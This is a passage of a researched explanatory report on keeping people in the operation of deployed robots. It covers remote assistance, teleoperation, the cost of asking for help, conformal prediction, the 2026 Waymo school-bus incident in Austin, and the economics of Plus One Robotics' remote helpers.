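# Human-in-the-loop operation of deployed robots: when it helps safety and adoption, and when it does not

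## What people do in the operation of a robot, and why designers keep them there

Robots sort parcels, put goods on warehouse shelves and carry dirty linen out of hospital wards, and at least one company now sells a humanoid for housework. Robots do much of this work without help. For the rest, companies assign people to answer the robots' queries, steer them from a distance, watch them, or work beside them. Engineers call this having a human in the loop.

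A robot arm that moves parcels one at a time from a heap to a conveyor may need a person's help when a parcel is torn. Software selects each parcel from a camera image and computes a confidence score for the choice. If the torn parcel lowers the score below a threshold, the arm stops, and a person at a desk elsewhere hears a beep and sees the image on a screen. The person clicks on the item to take, and the arm resumes work. Plus One Robotics, a Texas company that makes vision software for such arms, runs a similar remote service, according to Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*. The company says an answer usually takes about six seconds. *Managing Robots with Plus One Robotics* (2023), a case study by OnLogic, which supplies Plus One's computers, lists broken packages among the things that cause the robots difficulty.

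The person at the desk sometimes has to decide whether an item belongs on the conveyor, as well as which shape is a parcel. Erik Nieves, Plus One's chief executive, gives the example of a box that spills its contents. An arm could put every loose item on the conveyor, but the sorting machinery further down handles only parcels and would then jam or missort, so someone has to know that the items should not go there.

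A human in the loop is a person whose input or action is a planned part of a robot's routine operation, not only of its design or repair. The engineer who trained the vision software and the technician who replaces a worn suction cup do not count. An exception is a situation, such as the torn parcel, that the robot cannot resolve by itself, so it stops, retries or asks for help.

### Four roles

People in the loop do different jobs, which can be compared by asking who starts the contact, what the person sees, what they can change, and what the robot does meanwhile. The idea of sorting people by the information they need goes back at least to Scholtz's *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (2003).

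**Answering questions.** The robot's software starts the contact by sending a person only a still image and a few options. The arm waits until the answer comes. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, one of the company's remote helpers recounts clicking "Empty" in response to an image of an empty blue tote, after which the arm moved on to the next one. This is remote assistance, because the helper changes a single decision and the robot still carries out the movement itself. The weak point is that the software must register that it needs help. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (2021) warns that when only the robot can start the contact, a missed need for help degrades the work and may end in catastrophe.

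In **teleoperation**, a distant person controls the robot's movements directly. The humanoid NEO, from the American company 1X, works this way on chores it has not learned. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the owner books a session and gives the operator access by voice or phone. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, and steers its body. Rings at the robot's ears stay a different colour while the operator is connected.

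Assistance and teleoperation can overlap. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) presents a system in which a language model plans the robot's work. When a grasp fails, the model either orders another attempt or writes a request for help, for instance that it could not find the object. If it requests help, an operator performs the step by remote control and describes in a sentence what they did, and the model uses that description to plan the next steps. Some exceptions require teleoperation. *Mixed Reality Outperforms Virtual Reality for Remote Error Resolution in Pick-and-Place Tasks* (2025) used a scenario in which a robot has scattered objects around its workstation. The operator has to find them all, judge the condition of each, and discard or pack it, which takes more than one click on a still image.

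**Monitoring.** A monitor watches a working robot continuously and must step in when it makes a mistake. The robot sends no request for help, so it carries on until the monitor notices a problem. In a warehouse, the monitor can see the whole floor and reset a machine. DC Velocity's *Human workers take on new roles in a world of warehouse robots* describes a worker who spots a dropped package and gets the robot back on track before the entire system halts. Intervention does not always help, however. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites a search-and-rescue study that compared human-robot teams with fully autonomous ones. Operators helped when they redirected robots to cover the ground better or get through difficult terrain, but at other times their interventions were unnecessary or made things worse.

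**Sharing the workspace or the task.** DC Velocity also describes a mobile robot that can drive to the right rack but is poor at picking, so a worker there takes the goods off the shelf and puts them in the robot's totes. The worker sees the robot directly, without a screen, and can load it, walk around it or press its stop button. The robot waits or keeps moving under safeguards such as speed limits. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) ranks the people near a robot by their involvement, from the collaborator, who works on the same task, to the bystander, who shares part of the robot's area but neither its task nor its goal. A bystander is in the loop only if the robot's operation depends on them, for example because designers count on people to step aside.

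### Rare cases and the price of another nine

Much of the case for keeping people in the operation of robots comes from Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In July 2024 he published two short lists, *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, which draws on his almost five decades in the field, and *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*.

Brooks bases his argument on the difference between closed and open worlds. Chess programs could deal with special cases by brute force, he writes, because nothing unexpected can happen on a chessboard. Roads have rare hazards such as blizzards, tumbleweed and sheets of styrofoam, which human drivers handle with general abilities that have little to do with driving. A system without those abilities needs training for every such event. Unless someone carefully limits where the system works, its engineers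 face a "long tail" of unusual situations and need decades to find and provide for them all. Brooks adds that most successful deployments have a human somewhere in the loop, often the customer, whose intelligence "smooths the edges". The Roomba, for example, has a handle, and its owner does a small part of its job by lifting it out of trouble.

Two of the laws concern expectations. People who see a machine perform one task assume it has a general competence that it lacks. They also expect a robot to do what its appearance suggests, so it needs to meet that expectation. A third law, discussed below, concerns people's agency. The last is Brooks's rule of thumb for how long a robot technology takes to mature. After the laboratory demonstration, it needs ten or more years of steady improvement before it works 99.9% of the time at low cost, and every ten years after that add another nine to the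 reliability figure.

A robot that does 1,000 tasks a day has ten exceptions a day at 99% success and one at 99.9%. On Brooks's schedule, it would reach one exception every ten days about twenty years after the demonstration, and one every hundred days after about thirty years.

This is a veteran's generalisation, and he offers no data series for it. It is also based on decades in which engineers programmed most robot behaviour by hand, so learned behaviour may shorten the interval. Reports of fast progress do not yet contradict him. OnLogic says that one Plus One customer went from about 85% pick accuracy to 98% in six weeks, using data that included human answers. That is a vendor's figure for a single site, and 98% accuracy still leaves 20 exceptions per 1,000 picks.

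How much work robots leave for people depends as much on the volume they handle as on their success rate. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that Amazon's Robin arms handle up to six million packages a day. At that volume, a 99.9% success rate would still leave 6,000 exceptions daily. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023), by the same group, describes picking robust enough for deployment with "minimal human intervention". Even so, people would have steady work if only a tiny share of the packages needed their help.

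Many failures do not need a person, although the simple arithmetic assumes that they all do. *Stow* (2025) reports on Amazon robots that push items into crowded fabric bins. Human annotators checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts. Per 1,000 attempts, about 859 succeeded. Another 93 failed harmlessly because the arm kept hold of the item and sent it back for another try, which wasted 18 to 20 seconds on average. The remaining 48 ended in a defect, usually an item on the floor and occasionally damage, both of which need a person to put them right. The robots averaged 224 items an hour, close to the 243 of human workers on the same floor. At the robots' pace, a defect occurs roughly every five minutes.

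Many of the drops had the same causes as the harmless failures, but the sensors did not detect the problem in time. One soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and slid outside it. A robot cannot request help with an error it has not detected, so designers who rely only on the robot's requests will miss some of the failures that matter most.

### Other reasons for a person in the loop

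Stoppages are expensive. When an arm halts, an employee on site has to notice, walk over and fix the problem. *Robots work. People rule* by Plus One Robotics presents saving that walk as a main selling point. On the podcast Automated, Nieves says that large customers ask only whether the system reaches 2,200 picks an hour with three nines (99.9%) of uptime. Taken literally, that allows 3.6 seconds of standstill an hour, or about 29 seconds in an eight-hour shift. If a pause for help counts as standstill, that is enough time for four remote answers of six seconds each, but not for an employee to walk to the arm.

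For safety, unlike for uptime, designers want the robot to stop when it has a fault. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), the robot detects the fault and enters a safe state by itself, a person typically chooses the response, and the two carry it out together. Human override remains the last safeguard if the automatic ones fail. It helps little when the person lacks the time or means to act, and that person may become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for a system they had little control over. Remote control can also protect the operator. Brooks recalls that after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, iRobot's Packbots climbed rubble-covered stairs inside the wrecked reactor buildings and pointed their cameras at pressure gauges, in places too radioactive for people to work safely.

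Designers also keep people involved for the data their interventions provide. Nieves calls edge cases the most valuable data any system can have. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, explains the advantage for robot learning. The robot performs most of a task by itself and a person corrects it only in difficult moments, so human effort goes to the states in which the robot tends to fail, and nobody has to demonstrate the whole task repeatedly. One method in the survey, IntervenGen, uses a small number of human corrections to generate more around the same failures. Companies still have to select which interventions to learn from. Robotics 24/7 reports that Plus One discards some of its helpers' interventions so that the software does not learn from situations like the spilled box.

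People near a robot also want some say over it. One of Brooks's laws is that robots must not take away people's agency, particularly when the robots are failing. He describes hospital delivery robots that block a corridor while nurses try to push a critically ill patient through, and driverless cars that stopped on top of fire hoses. The firefighters could neither move the cars nor communicate with them. The cars had remote operators who could free them, but everyone on the street had to wait until one paid attention. A remote operator may therefore solve the operating company's problem without solving the bystander's. *Three Laws of Robot Design*, an article from the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, similarly argues that employees should be in control and feel that they are. Its author is a colleague of Brooks's, so the article does not independently confirm his view.

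The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which governs machinery, requires a supervisory function for some machines. According to HMS Networks, a vendor of industrial communication equipment, autonomous mobile machinery must let a supervisor receive information about it remotely, which the company links to safe remote stopping. A maker of driverless warehouse trucks therefore has to plan for a supervisor, however reliable the trucks become. The requirement concerns mobile machinery, so it isn't a reason to keep a helper for a fixed picking arm.

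### A permanent part or a temporary one?

Some companies that employ these people regard them as temporary. 1X describes teleoperation as a short-term plan on the way to a fully autonomous NEO, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, and its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expects data from early customers to make that autonomy possible. Even Plus One Robotics compares its helpers to training wheels while the software learns, and says it will rely on them less over time.

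A harsher view is that the person stands in for autonomy that does not exist. BGR calls NEO under remote control a "very high-tech puppet". TecnoAndroid's *Neo, il robot domestico, ecco cosa fa davvero* reports that the programmer John Carmack would describe such products as remotely guided home services until they achieve real independence. The criticism is stronger when the company does not disclose the remote control. SMARTmania writes that remote operators partly controlled the Optimus humanoids that poured drinks for guests at a Tesla event in October 2024, and that Elon Musk did not mention this on stage. Brooks accuses several firms of a "fake it until you make it" strategy. He says that remote staff were helping San Francisco's driverless cars every couple of minutes, and that universities with campus delivery robots are buying an appearance of progress, but he cites no records for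 either claim. 1X, by contrast, tells buyers about the operator and offers the remote sessions as a feature.

Nieves takes the opposite position from Børnich. He told Robotics 24/7 that a warehouse that trained its software on every product in the building and then sent everyone home would run for about two days, until a new package or promotional wrapper turned up. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (2019) keeps a human supervisor at every level of autonomy, even the one where robots are as reliable as human experts. Nieves and Børnich both have a commercial interest in their forecasts, since Nieves sells remote helpers and Børnich sells the prospect of doing without them.

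People disagree about whether robots will need human support permanently partly because they count different things. Suppose a company's robots improve from completing 99% of tasks without help to 99.9%, while the company grows from 1,000 tasks a day to 10,000. The share of tasks that need a person falls to a tenth of what it was, but people still handle ten exceptions a day. Those who think support is temporary can cite the falling rate, and those who think it is permanent can cite the unchanged workload. It is still unclear whether the rate keeps falling at a site where the goods and packaging keep changing, or whether new exceptions arrive about as fast as engineers remove the old ones.

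## How a robot asks for help, and what a wrong answer does

Each exception that a robot refers to a person goes through much the same cycle. The robot's software detects low confidence or a failure. The robot stops or holds its position while the software turns the problem into a question, usually with a picture and a few options. A person answers. The software either checks the answer against other measurements or accepts it unchecked, and the robot acts.

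A request for help can fail at any step. Software that doesn't detect its own mistake never sends a question. A poorly framed question can lead even a careful helper to give an answer that the software misreads. Helpers also make mistakes, and if nothing checks the answer, the robot acts on it. The robot stands still while it waits for an answer, and the wait is longer when many robots share few helpers.

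### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the robot's own choice is wrong in the case at hand, and h the chance that the helper's answer is wrong. A wrong action costs C. Asking costs c, which covers the helper's time and the robot's idle time. A robot that acts alone has an expected loss of p × C. A robot that asks and follows the answer has an expected loss of h × C + c. Asking is therefore the cheaper choice when

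(p − h) × C > c.

Suppose a missorted parcel costs $5 and a question costs 10 cents. If the robot has a 10% chance of being wrong and the helper has a 2% chance, asking reduces the expected loss by 40 cents, so the robot should ask. If the robot's chance of error is only 3%, asking reduces the expected loss by 5 cents, so the robot should continue without asking. The break-even point is a 4% chance of robot error.

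The break-even point falls as the stakes rise. If the mistake costs $500, the arm should ask as soon as its chance of error exceeds 2.02%. But the break-even point never falls below h, the helper's own chance of error. When the helper is more likely to be wrong than the robot, following the helper's answer makes things worse however much is at stake, yet designers are tempted to add a person precisely when the stakes are high. A designer who assumes that helpers are always right (h = 0) makes the robot ask too often, because the break-even point in the parcel example then falls from 4% to 2%.

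### Estimating the robot's chance of error

It is difficult to know p. Most robot software attaches a confidence score to its choices, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the choice is right nine times out of ten. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses examples people have already labelled to turn unreliable scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a known rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. The language models used in the paper are long out of date, but the method does not depend on them.

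In one example, a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a score. To find out how high a score has to be before the robot can rely on it, the researchers collected 400 example situations and labelled the right option in each. For every example they subtracted the right option's score from one, so a large result means that the model gave the right option a low score.

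In the simplest version of the method, with a target of 85%, the software sorts these 400 results from smallest to largest and takes the 341st, because 85% of 401 rounds up to 341. If that result is 0.7, the software keeps every option in a new situation that scores at least 0.3, which is 1 minus 0.7. If only one option is left, the robot acts on it. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal one 0.35, the software keeps both, and the robot asks which one the person meant.

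The set will contain the right option at least 85% of the time if new situations come from the same distribution as the examples. (The researchers made the threshold slightly stricter so that this guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular examples they drew.) For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest score the right action received at any step, which extends the guarantee to the whole plan.

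The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, but poor scores make the sets larger, so the robot asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options in the list regardless of their content, the system still reached its target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L, the model the researchers mainly used.

Even with the better model, the robot asks for help often. On a real mobile robot in an office kitchen, help raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%. A simpler thresholding method needed help in 81% of the kitchen cases to reach the same share. In a test where an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unknown tastes, help raised the share from 41% to 76%, and the robot asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. The researchers made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, so the rates are a poor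 guide to how often a robot would ask in a warehouse, but they do show how much human attention it can take to meet a success target. A follow-up, *LBAP* (2024), adds an estimate of whether an action is feasible, to bring the model's confidence closer to its actual success rate.

Unlike the rule above, which weighs the burden of asking a question, Ren and colleagues' rule has the user choose a success rate. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly. Ren and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest extending the method to account for human error.

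### Errors that raise no question

A robot does not ask for help when it is confident in a wrong answer. Conformal prediction limits how often this happens but cannot eliminate it. With an 85% target, up to 15% of the robot's sets of possible options may lack the right one. If such a set contains several wrong options, the robot asks for help, and the person sees that none fits and halts the robot. If it contains only one, the robot carries out that option without asking.

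The guarantee also covers only the planning. If the vision software labels the metal bowl as plastic, the planner finds one sensible option and sends the metal bowl to the microwave. The arm may also fail to carry out a correct plan. In the kitchen test, 87% of the plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, and answers to planning questions could not have closed that gap. The guarantee no longer holds when the robot meets situations unlike those in the examples, such as the new promotional wrapper that Nieves warns about. The error rate is then unknown until someone collects new examples.

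Failure detectors deal with part of this by monitoring the movement itself. A typical detector compares sensor readings during a task with readings from successful runs, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. ARMADA, a research system from 2025, uses this kind of alarm to call a person. A low threshold wastes helpers' time on false alarms, while a high one lets failures through. Detection can also come too late, as with many of the drops by Amazon's stowing robots. These detectors also have little evidence of an error when the robot does the wrong thing smoothly. An arm that sets the wrong box neatly on the conveyor produces much the same readings as one that sets down the right box.

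### Asking whoever is at the lift

Some robots have precisely known limits. The CoBots, built at Carnegie Mellon University, are wheeled robots that carry objects, deliver spoken messages and escort visitors around an office building. They have no arms, so they cannot press a lift button. For that step p is 100%, and the robot only has to decide whom to ask.

*Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes how CoBot-2 travelled among four floors without a supervisor. It covered more than 8.7 km in two weeks of daily runs, and by the team's later count, four CoBots drove more than 1,000 km in three years. The robot navigates with a depth camera and a laser range-finder, but it needs help with the lifts. It asks a bystander to push the button, show it on a touch screen which of the two lifts is going its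 way, and hold the door. Inside, it asks someone to press the floor number and tell it when the lift reaches that floor. The designers chose these helpers because they were already taking the lift, so helping takes them little extra effort.

If a passenger names the wrong floor, CoBot-2 leaves the lift, detects the error and plans a new route, which starts with asking for help to get back in. The mistake adds one lift ride. The robot identifies the floor with an infrared camera that reads reflective markers on the ceiling, so its check doesn't depend on the passenger's answer. The team also trained software to read the lift's floor display from camera images. The software took the majority of the last three readings, and the robot asked a person when the reading was too uncertain.

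Sometimes nobody is at the lift to help the robot. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, asked 50 people in a web survey what it should do then. Most thought it should check for people at the lift before disturbing anyone in an office, and 80% said they would be more willing to leave their desk if it had. Most said they would walk up to 15 metres, and 17.4% would come from anywhere in the building. After one trip, 69% would help again within eight hours if nobody else had been at the lift, but only 47% would if another person had turned up in the meantime, making the trip unnecessary.

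The two researchers built these preferences into the robot's planning. A CoBot goes to the lift and waits for a limited time. If nobody helps, it estimates the cost of trying each office. The estimate includes the robot's travel, the chance that the occupant is in and free, how recently and how often that person has helped, the walk back together, and the chance that somebody at the lift has made the trip unnecessary. It also includes the chance that the person agrees to help and then fails, for instance because they don't know how to use the coffee machine. This chance is h in the cost rule. The robot goes to the office with the lowest estimated cost, and on to another if the person refuses. Calculating every chain of refusals would take too long in a large building, so the robot uses a fixed penalty for failure instead.

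Rosenthal and Veloso report that, in simulation and on the real robot, this approach completed tasks faster than waiting at the lift indefinitely, while limiting the number of people the robot interrupted. According to MIT Technology Review's *Next generation robot needs your help*, a CoBot with nobody nearby could also e-mail the whole office.

The survey respondents had signed up for a university study, and their answers describe what they said they would do. Nurses on a ward or shoppers in a hurry may be less patient with a robot that needs a button pressed. The lift is also an easy case because almost anybody can press a button correctly.

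### Helpers differ more than their confidence does

Judging what a robot should do next is harder, and the January 2026 study *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* shows how much the outcome depends on who does it. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels, each with a point where the robot would get stuck or choose badly. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by choosing a place for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation and compared how much of the tunnel the robot covered with how much it covered without help.

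The eleven novices stepped in earlier than the others, often as soon as the robot stalled. The five experts and eleven people of intermediate experience gave it more time to free itself. Experts also steered the robot away from trouble, whereas in one tunnel novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty. Robots helped by experts or intermediates covered significantly more ground than the robot alone. Help from novices produced no significant gain, and some of their interventions reduced coverage. In one tunnel the unaided robot did better than the helped ones, because it ran well until a late wrong turn that few participants noticed.

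Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well their interventions worked. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, experts at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, even though the intermediates' interventions worked better than the novices'. A company that weighted its helpers' answers by confidence would have given novices more weight than intermediates.

There were only five experts, and eight of the 27 participants did not complete the confidence ratings, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. The task also differs from answering a robot's question, because participants had to decide when to help. Most of them, especially novices, would have preferred the robot to ask. If it did, novices would no longer have to judge when to help, which they did badly, but they would still have to choose where to send the robot.

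Vaccaro and colleagues found a related result in a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments that combined people with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and the combination tended to gain when the people were better than the software. The experiments didn't involve robots, so they don't give a value of h for a parcel arm or a delivery robot. But given these results, a company can't safely assume that adding a person improves a decision. It can check by testing its helpers on cases with known answers.

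### The school bus in Austin

Federal investigators have documented, almost second by second, a case in which a self-driving car asked for help and got a wrong answer. The stakes and the public record on a road differ from those in a warehouse, but the car stopped, asked for help and acted on the answer, as a parcel arm does.

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, uses video evidence to describe what followed. An empty driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached from the opposite direction and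 was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The car handled the early steps of the cycle well by stopping and asking, but it combined two questions in one. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If the software had asked about the vehicle and the signals separately, it could have compared each answer with what its own sensors showed. The investigators have not named the wording as a cause, and their preliminary account does not explain why the agent said no or what the agent's screen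 showed.

Waymo maintains that its agents do not control its cars. It writes in *Advice, not control* (2026) that they give advice "which the system can decide to use or reject", so the design allows the software to check an agent's answer. On East Oltorf Street, the car still moved off after the agent answered. Investigators have not yet established whether the software's own assessment had come to agree with the agent's or the agent's answer outweighed it.

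Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, for a different reason. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the road-safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo explained that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes set off again because the software calculated that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The fault appeared with a software release, deployed widely in mid-September 2025, that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. It led to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo attributed the fault entirely to the software and did not mention remote assistance. The cars had responded correctly to the bus at first, then made a confident error of the kind described above.

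By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus. The January incident happened two months later. The update does not protect a car when a helper wrongly tells it that the bus's signals are off.

More incidents followed, and the NTSB added one from 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 9 November 2026 the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo had declared the update complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had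 received no citations since March. The query is meant to determine what caused the later incidents, so it may show whether other wrong answers contributed. The NTSB's findings may not appear until early 2027, because its investigation was likely to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that it is confident they do so more safely than human drivers, but it gave no rates in that statement to support the comparison. Even if Waymo is right, its car had stopped correctly in this case, and the remote agent, whose role was to help when the software was uncertain, gave an answer that led the car to pass the bus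 illegally.

### Requiring the robot and the helper to agree

When a robot asks for help, the helper's judgement usually replaces its own. Alternatively, the robot can act only when the two agree. Suppose that in 1,000 doubtful cases, each with one right and one wrong action, the robot would choose wrongly in 10% and the helper in 2%. If the robot always follows the helper, it acts wrongly 20 times. If the two must agree and their errors are independent, the robot acts wrongly only when both are wrong, which is 2% of 10% of cases, or two in 1,000.

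The drawback is that the robot stops more often. The robot and the helper disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 116 cases (only the robot is wrong in 98, and only the helper in 18). In each of these cases, the robot stays where it is until someone resolves the disagreement.

If the robot's mistakes are independent of the helper's, the robot is wrong no more often on cases the helper finds difficult than on any others, so it shares 10% of the helper's mistakes. The benefit shrinks quickly as that share rises.

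| Rule, for 1,000 doubtful cases | Wrong actions | Cases in which the robot stays stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts alone | 100 | 0 |
| Robot follows the helper | 20 | 0 |
| Both must agree; robot shares 10% of the helper's mistakes (independent) | 2 | 116 |
| Both must agree; robot shares half of them | 10 | 100 |
| Both must agree; robot shares all of them | 20 | 80 |

In the last row the agreement rule prevents none of the helper's mistakes and still causes 80 stops.

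Remote helpers are likely to make the same mistakes as the robot because they look through its cameras. Low sun can wash out a red lamp for both the vision software and the helper, and neither can read a parcel label that is hidden from the camera. A still picture of a flashing light may show it while it is off. The software also refers cases that are hard to read, so they include a higher share of bad pictures than ordinary work does. A question that suggests the robot's own guess can add to the problem. Nobody has yet shown that any of this happened in Austin.

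A designer can restore some independence by giving the robot and the person different evidence. The CoBot's ceiling markers, for example, give it evidence about the floor that is separate from a passenger's word. A remote helper could get video instead of a still image, or a second camera view from another angle, or the robot could compare the helper's answer with data from a sensor the helper doesn't see. Hiding the robot's guess until the helper has answered would also help.

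If the robot and the helper make independent errors, requiring them to agree avoids 18 wrong actions per 1,000 cases and adds 116 stops, so it is worthwhile when a wrong action is more than about 6.4 times as bad as a stop. If the robot shares half of the helper's mistakes, that threshold rises to 10. Driving past children boarding a bus is far above the threshold, but a missorted parcel may well fall below it, in which case the arm should follow the helper.

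For the bus, the rule can also require agreement between the software and the agent only for moving off. Either one should be able to keep the car waiting, because a car that waits when the signals are off loses only a little time. If the software in the Austin car still registered the flashing lights when the answer came, this rule would have held the car until the bus put its stop arms away. It would be a bad rule for a car stopped on a railway crossing or a fire hose, where staying put is the dangerous choice.

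## Remote help for warehouse and indoor delivery robots

If a remote helper makes a mistake about a parcel, the parcel usually just goes to the wrong place, so a company can let a picking arm act on the helper's click without a second check. Warehouse operators mostly care how fast help arrives and how often the robots need it. Hospital managers, whose robots carry medicines and samples, also need to know whether a robot reduces or adds to staff workload.

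### Rescuing a picking arm

In the torn-parcel example, the robot arm sent its request for help before attempting a pick. In a short paper on one of its early systems, Plus One Robotics describes rescues that begin after a failed pick, when the vision software has chosen badly or the gripper has behaved unexpectedly. The system detects the failure and sends a request to a waiting helper, whom the company calls a crew chief. The rescue then proceeds as in the torn-parcel example, and the system stores the request and the answer so that engineers can later retrain the software on them.

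The crew chiefs work day and night shifts at the company's San Antonio headquarters. Erik Nieves, the chief executive, told DC Velocity that the job requires quick reactions and good judgement but no engineering degree, and suits people who play video games.

Remote workers can't replace a broken part or clear a floor. When a vacuum cup blows out or a box bursts and scatters DVDs, to use Nieves's examples, the crew chief alerts someone on site, usually from the maintenance department. Drivers at the company Phantom Auto, who steered warehouse forklifts from an office, also had to call an employee in the building when something physical went wrong.

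Other faults can be handled remotely at first but eventually need a repair on site. A suction cup that is wearing out makes picks fail repeatedly. Software with no model of wear may keep trying, but a remote operator can recognise the pattern and choose items the cup can still hold until somebody replaces it. Christina Gomez-Terry, Plus One's vice president of operations, told Robotics & Automation News in June 2026 that hoses tear after about half a million cycles, not always in the same place, and in ways her engineers cannot reproduce in the laboratory. Somebody then has to fit a new hose, so the site needs spares in stock.

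Plus One Robotics acknowledges in *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* that a site with one robot and an employee who is usually free to attend to it can manage without remote help. The company bases its argument for remote help on large buildings with many robots. A square warehouse of 500,000 square feet, the size it mentions, is about 215 metres along each side, so it takes several minutes to walk across.

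### What the company's figures imply

Plus One's most complete figures come from 60 robots at five of its customers. Remote helpers stepped in on 3.8 million of 250 million picks, or about 1.5%. The company says its helpers respond within two to five seconds, that the robot stands still for five to ten seconds each time, and that helpers can correct more than 98% of problems remotely.

Plus One chose the sample itself and does not report how many parcels went to the wrong place because a helper clicked on the wrong thing. The figures still give an idea of the workload. Each robot averaged about 4.2 million picks, enough for a hose like those Gomez-Terry described to tear eight times. If all the picks took place within one year, each robot requested help about 170 times a day. A 98% success rate would leave 76,000 problems for people on site, or three or four per robot per day. Sites that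 buy remote help therefore still need someone who can reach the robot.

The company makes two very different claims about savings. It calculates that 300,000 interventions in a single warehouse would cost about $15 million with local staff and $750,000 with remote helpers, a saving of $47.50 per intervention. It also says that the five customers saved nearly $5 million in 2023, which is about $1.30 per intervention across 3.8 million interventions. At $47.50 each, the customers would have saved about $180 million.

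Plus One does not explain how it arrived at either claim, but the two can be compared by how long the robot stands still. If that downtime accounts for most of the cost, a local rescue that costs 20 times as much as a remote one also takes about 20 times as long, or 100 to 200 seconds instead of five to ten. This fits the company's remark that walking to the robot can take minutes. Remote help would then save 95 to 190 seconds each time.

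| | Single-warehouse calculation | Five customers |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 300,000 | 3.8 million |
| Claimed saving | $14.25 million | nearly $5 million |
| Saving per intervention | $47.50 | about $1.30 |
| Implied cost of one hour's standstill | $900 to $1,800 | $25 to $50 |

The range in the last row of the second column is roughly what an hour of one worker's time costs an American employer. The range in the first column makes sense only if a stopped arm holds up much of the building, for instance because parcels back up behind it. Some stops do that, but the average one seems unlikely to.

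The two calculations may also compare remote help with different alternatives. If on-site staff had dealt with all 3.8 million interventions at 100 to 200 seconds each, every robot would have stood still for 1,800 to 3,500 hours, or 20% to 40% of a year. Rather than accept that, a warehouse would have the arm skip the difficult item or push it into a lane for manual sorting, which costs much less than $50. The calculations may also cover different periods, since it isn't clear whether the 250 million picks were all made in 2023. If the picks cover several years and the saving covers only one, the saving per intervention is higher than $1.30, but the picks would have to cover 36 years to close the whole gap.

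The smaller figure is safer for planning because it at least refers to actual customers. An independent study could settle the matter by using the same robots with and without remote help on randomly assigned shifts. It would record how long each stop lasted, what caused it, who ended it, and whether other machines had to wait. It would also measure parcels sorted per hour, sorting errors, damage, minutes of on-site labour and the fee for the service. In some of the shifts without remote help, the arm should set difficult items aside, since that is the cheap alternative a warehouse would actually consider.

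### Delivery robots and the staff around them

Delivery robots need people even when nothing goes wrong. At UT Southwestern's hospital in Texas, where the robot is Diligent Robotics' Moxi, a nurse requests a portable heart monitor at a kiosk. For a pickup, a nurse puts the monitor in a locked drawer of the robot and sends it off. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* (2026) describes a hospital pharmacy where staff pack infusions into a robot's compartments and enter the destination on its screen. In a hotel, a receptionist typically loads the robot and the guest empties it, so staff do less of the work.

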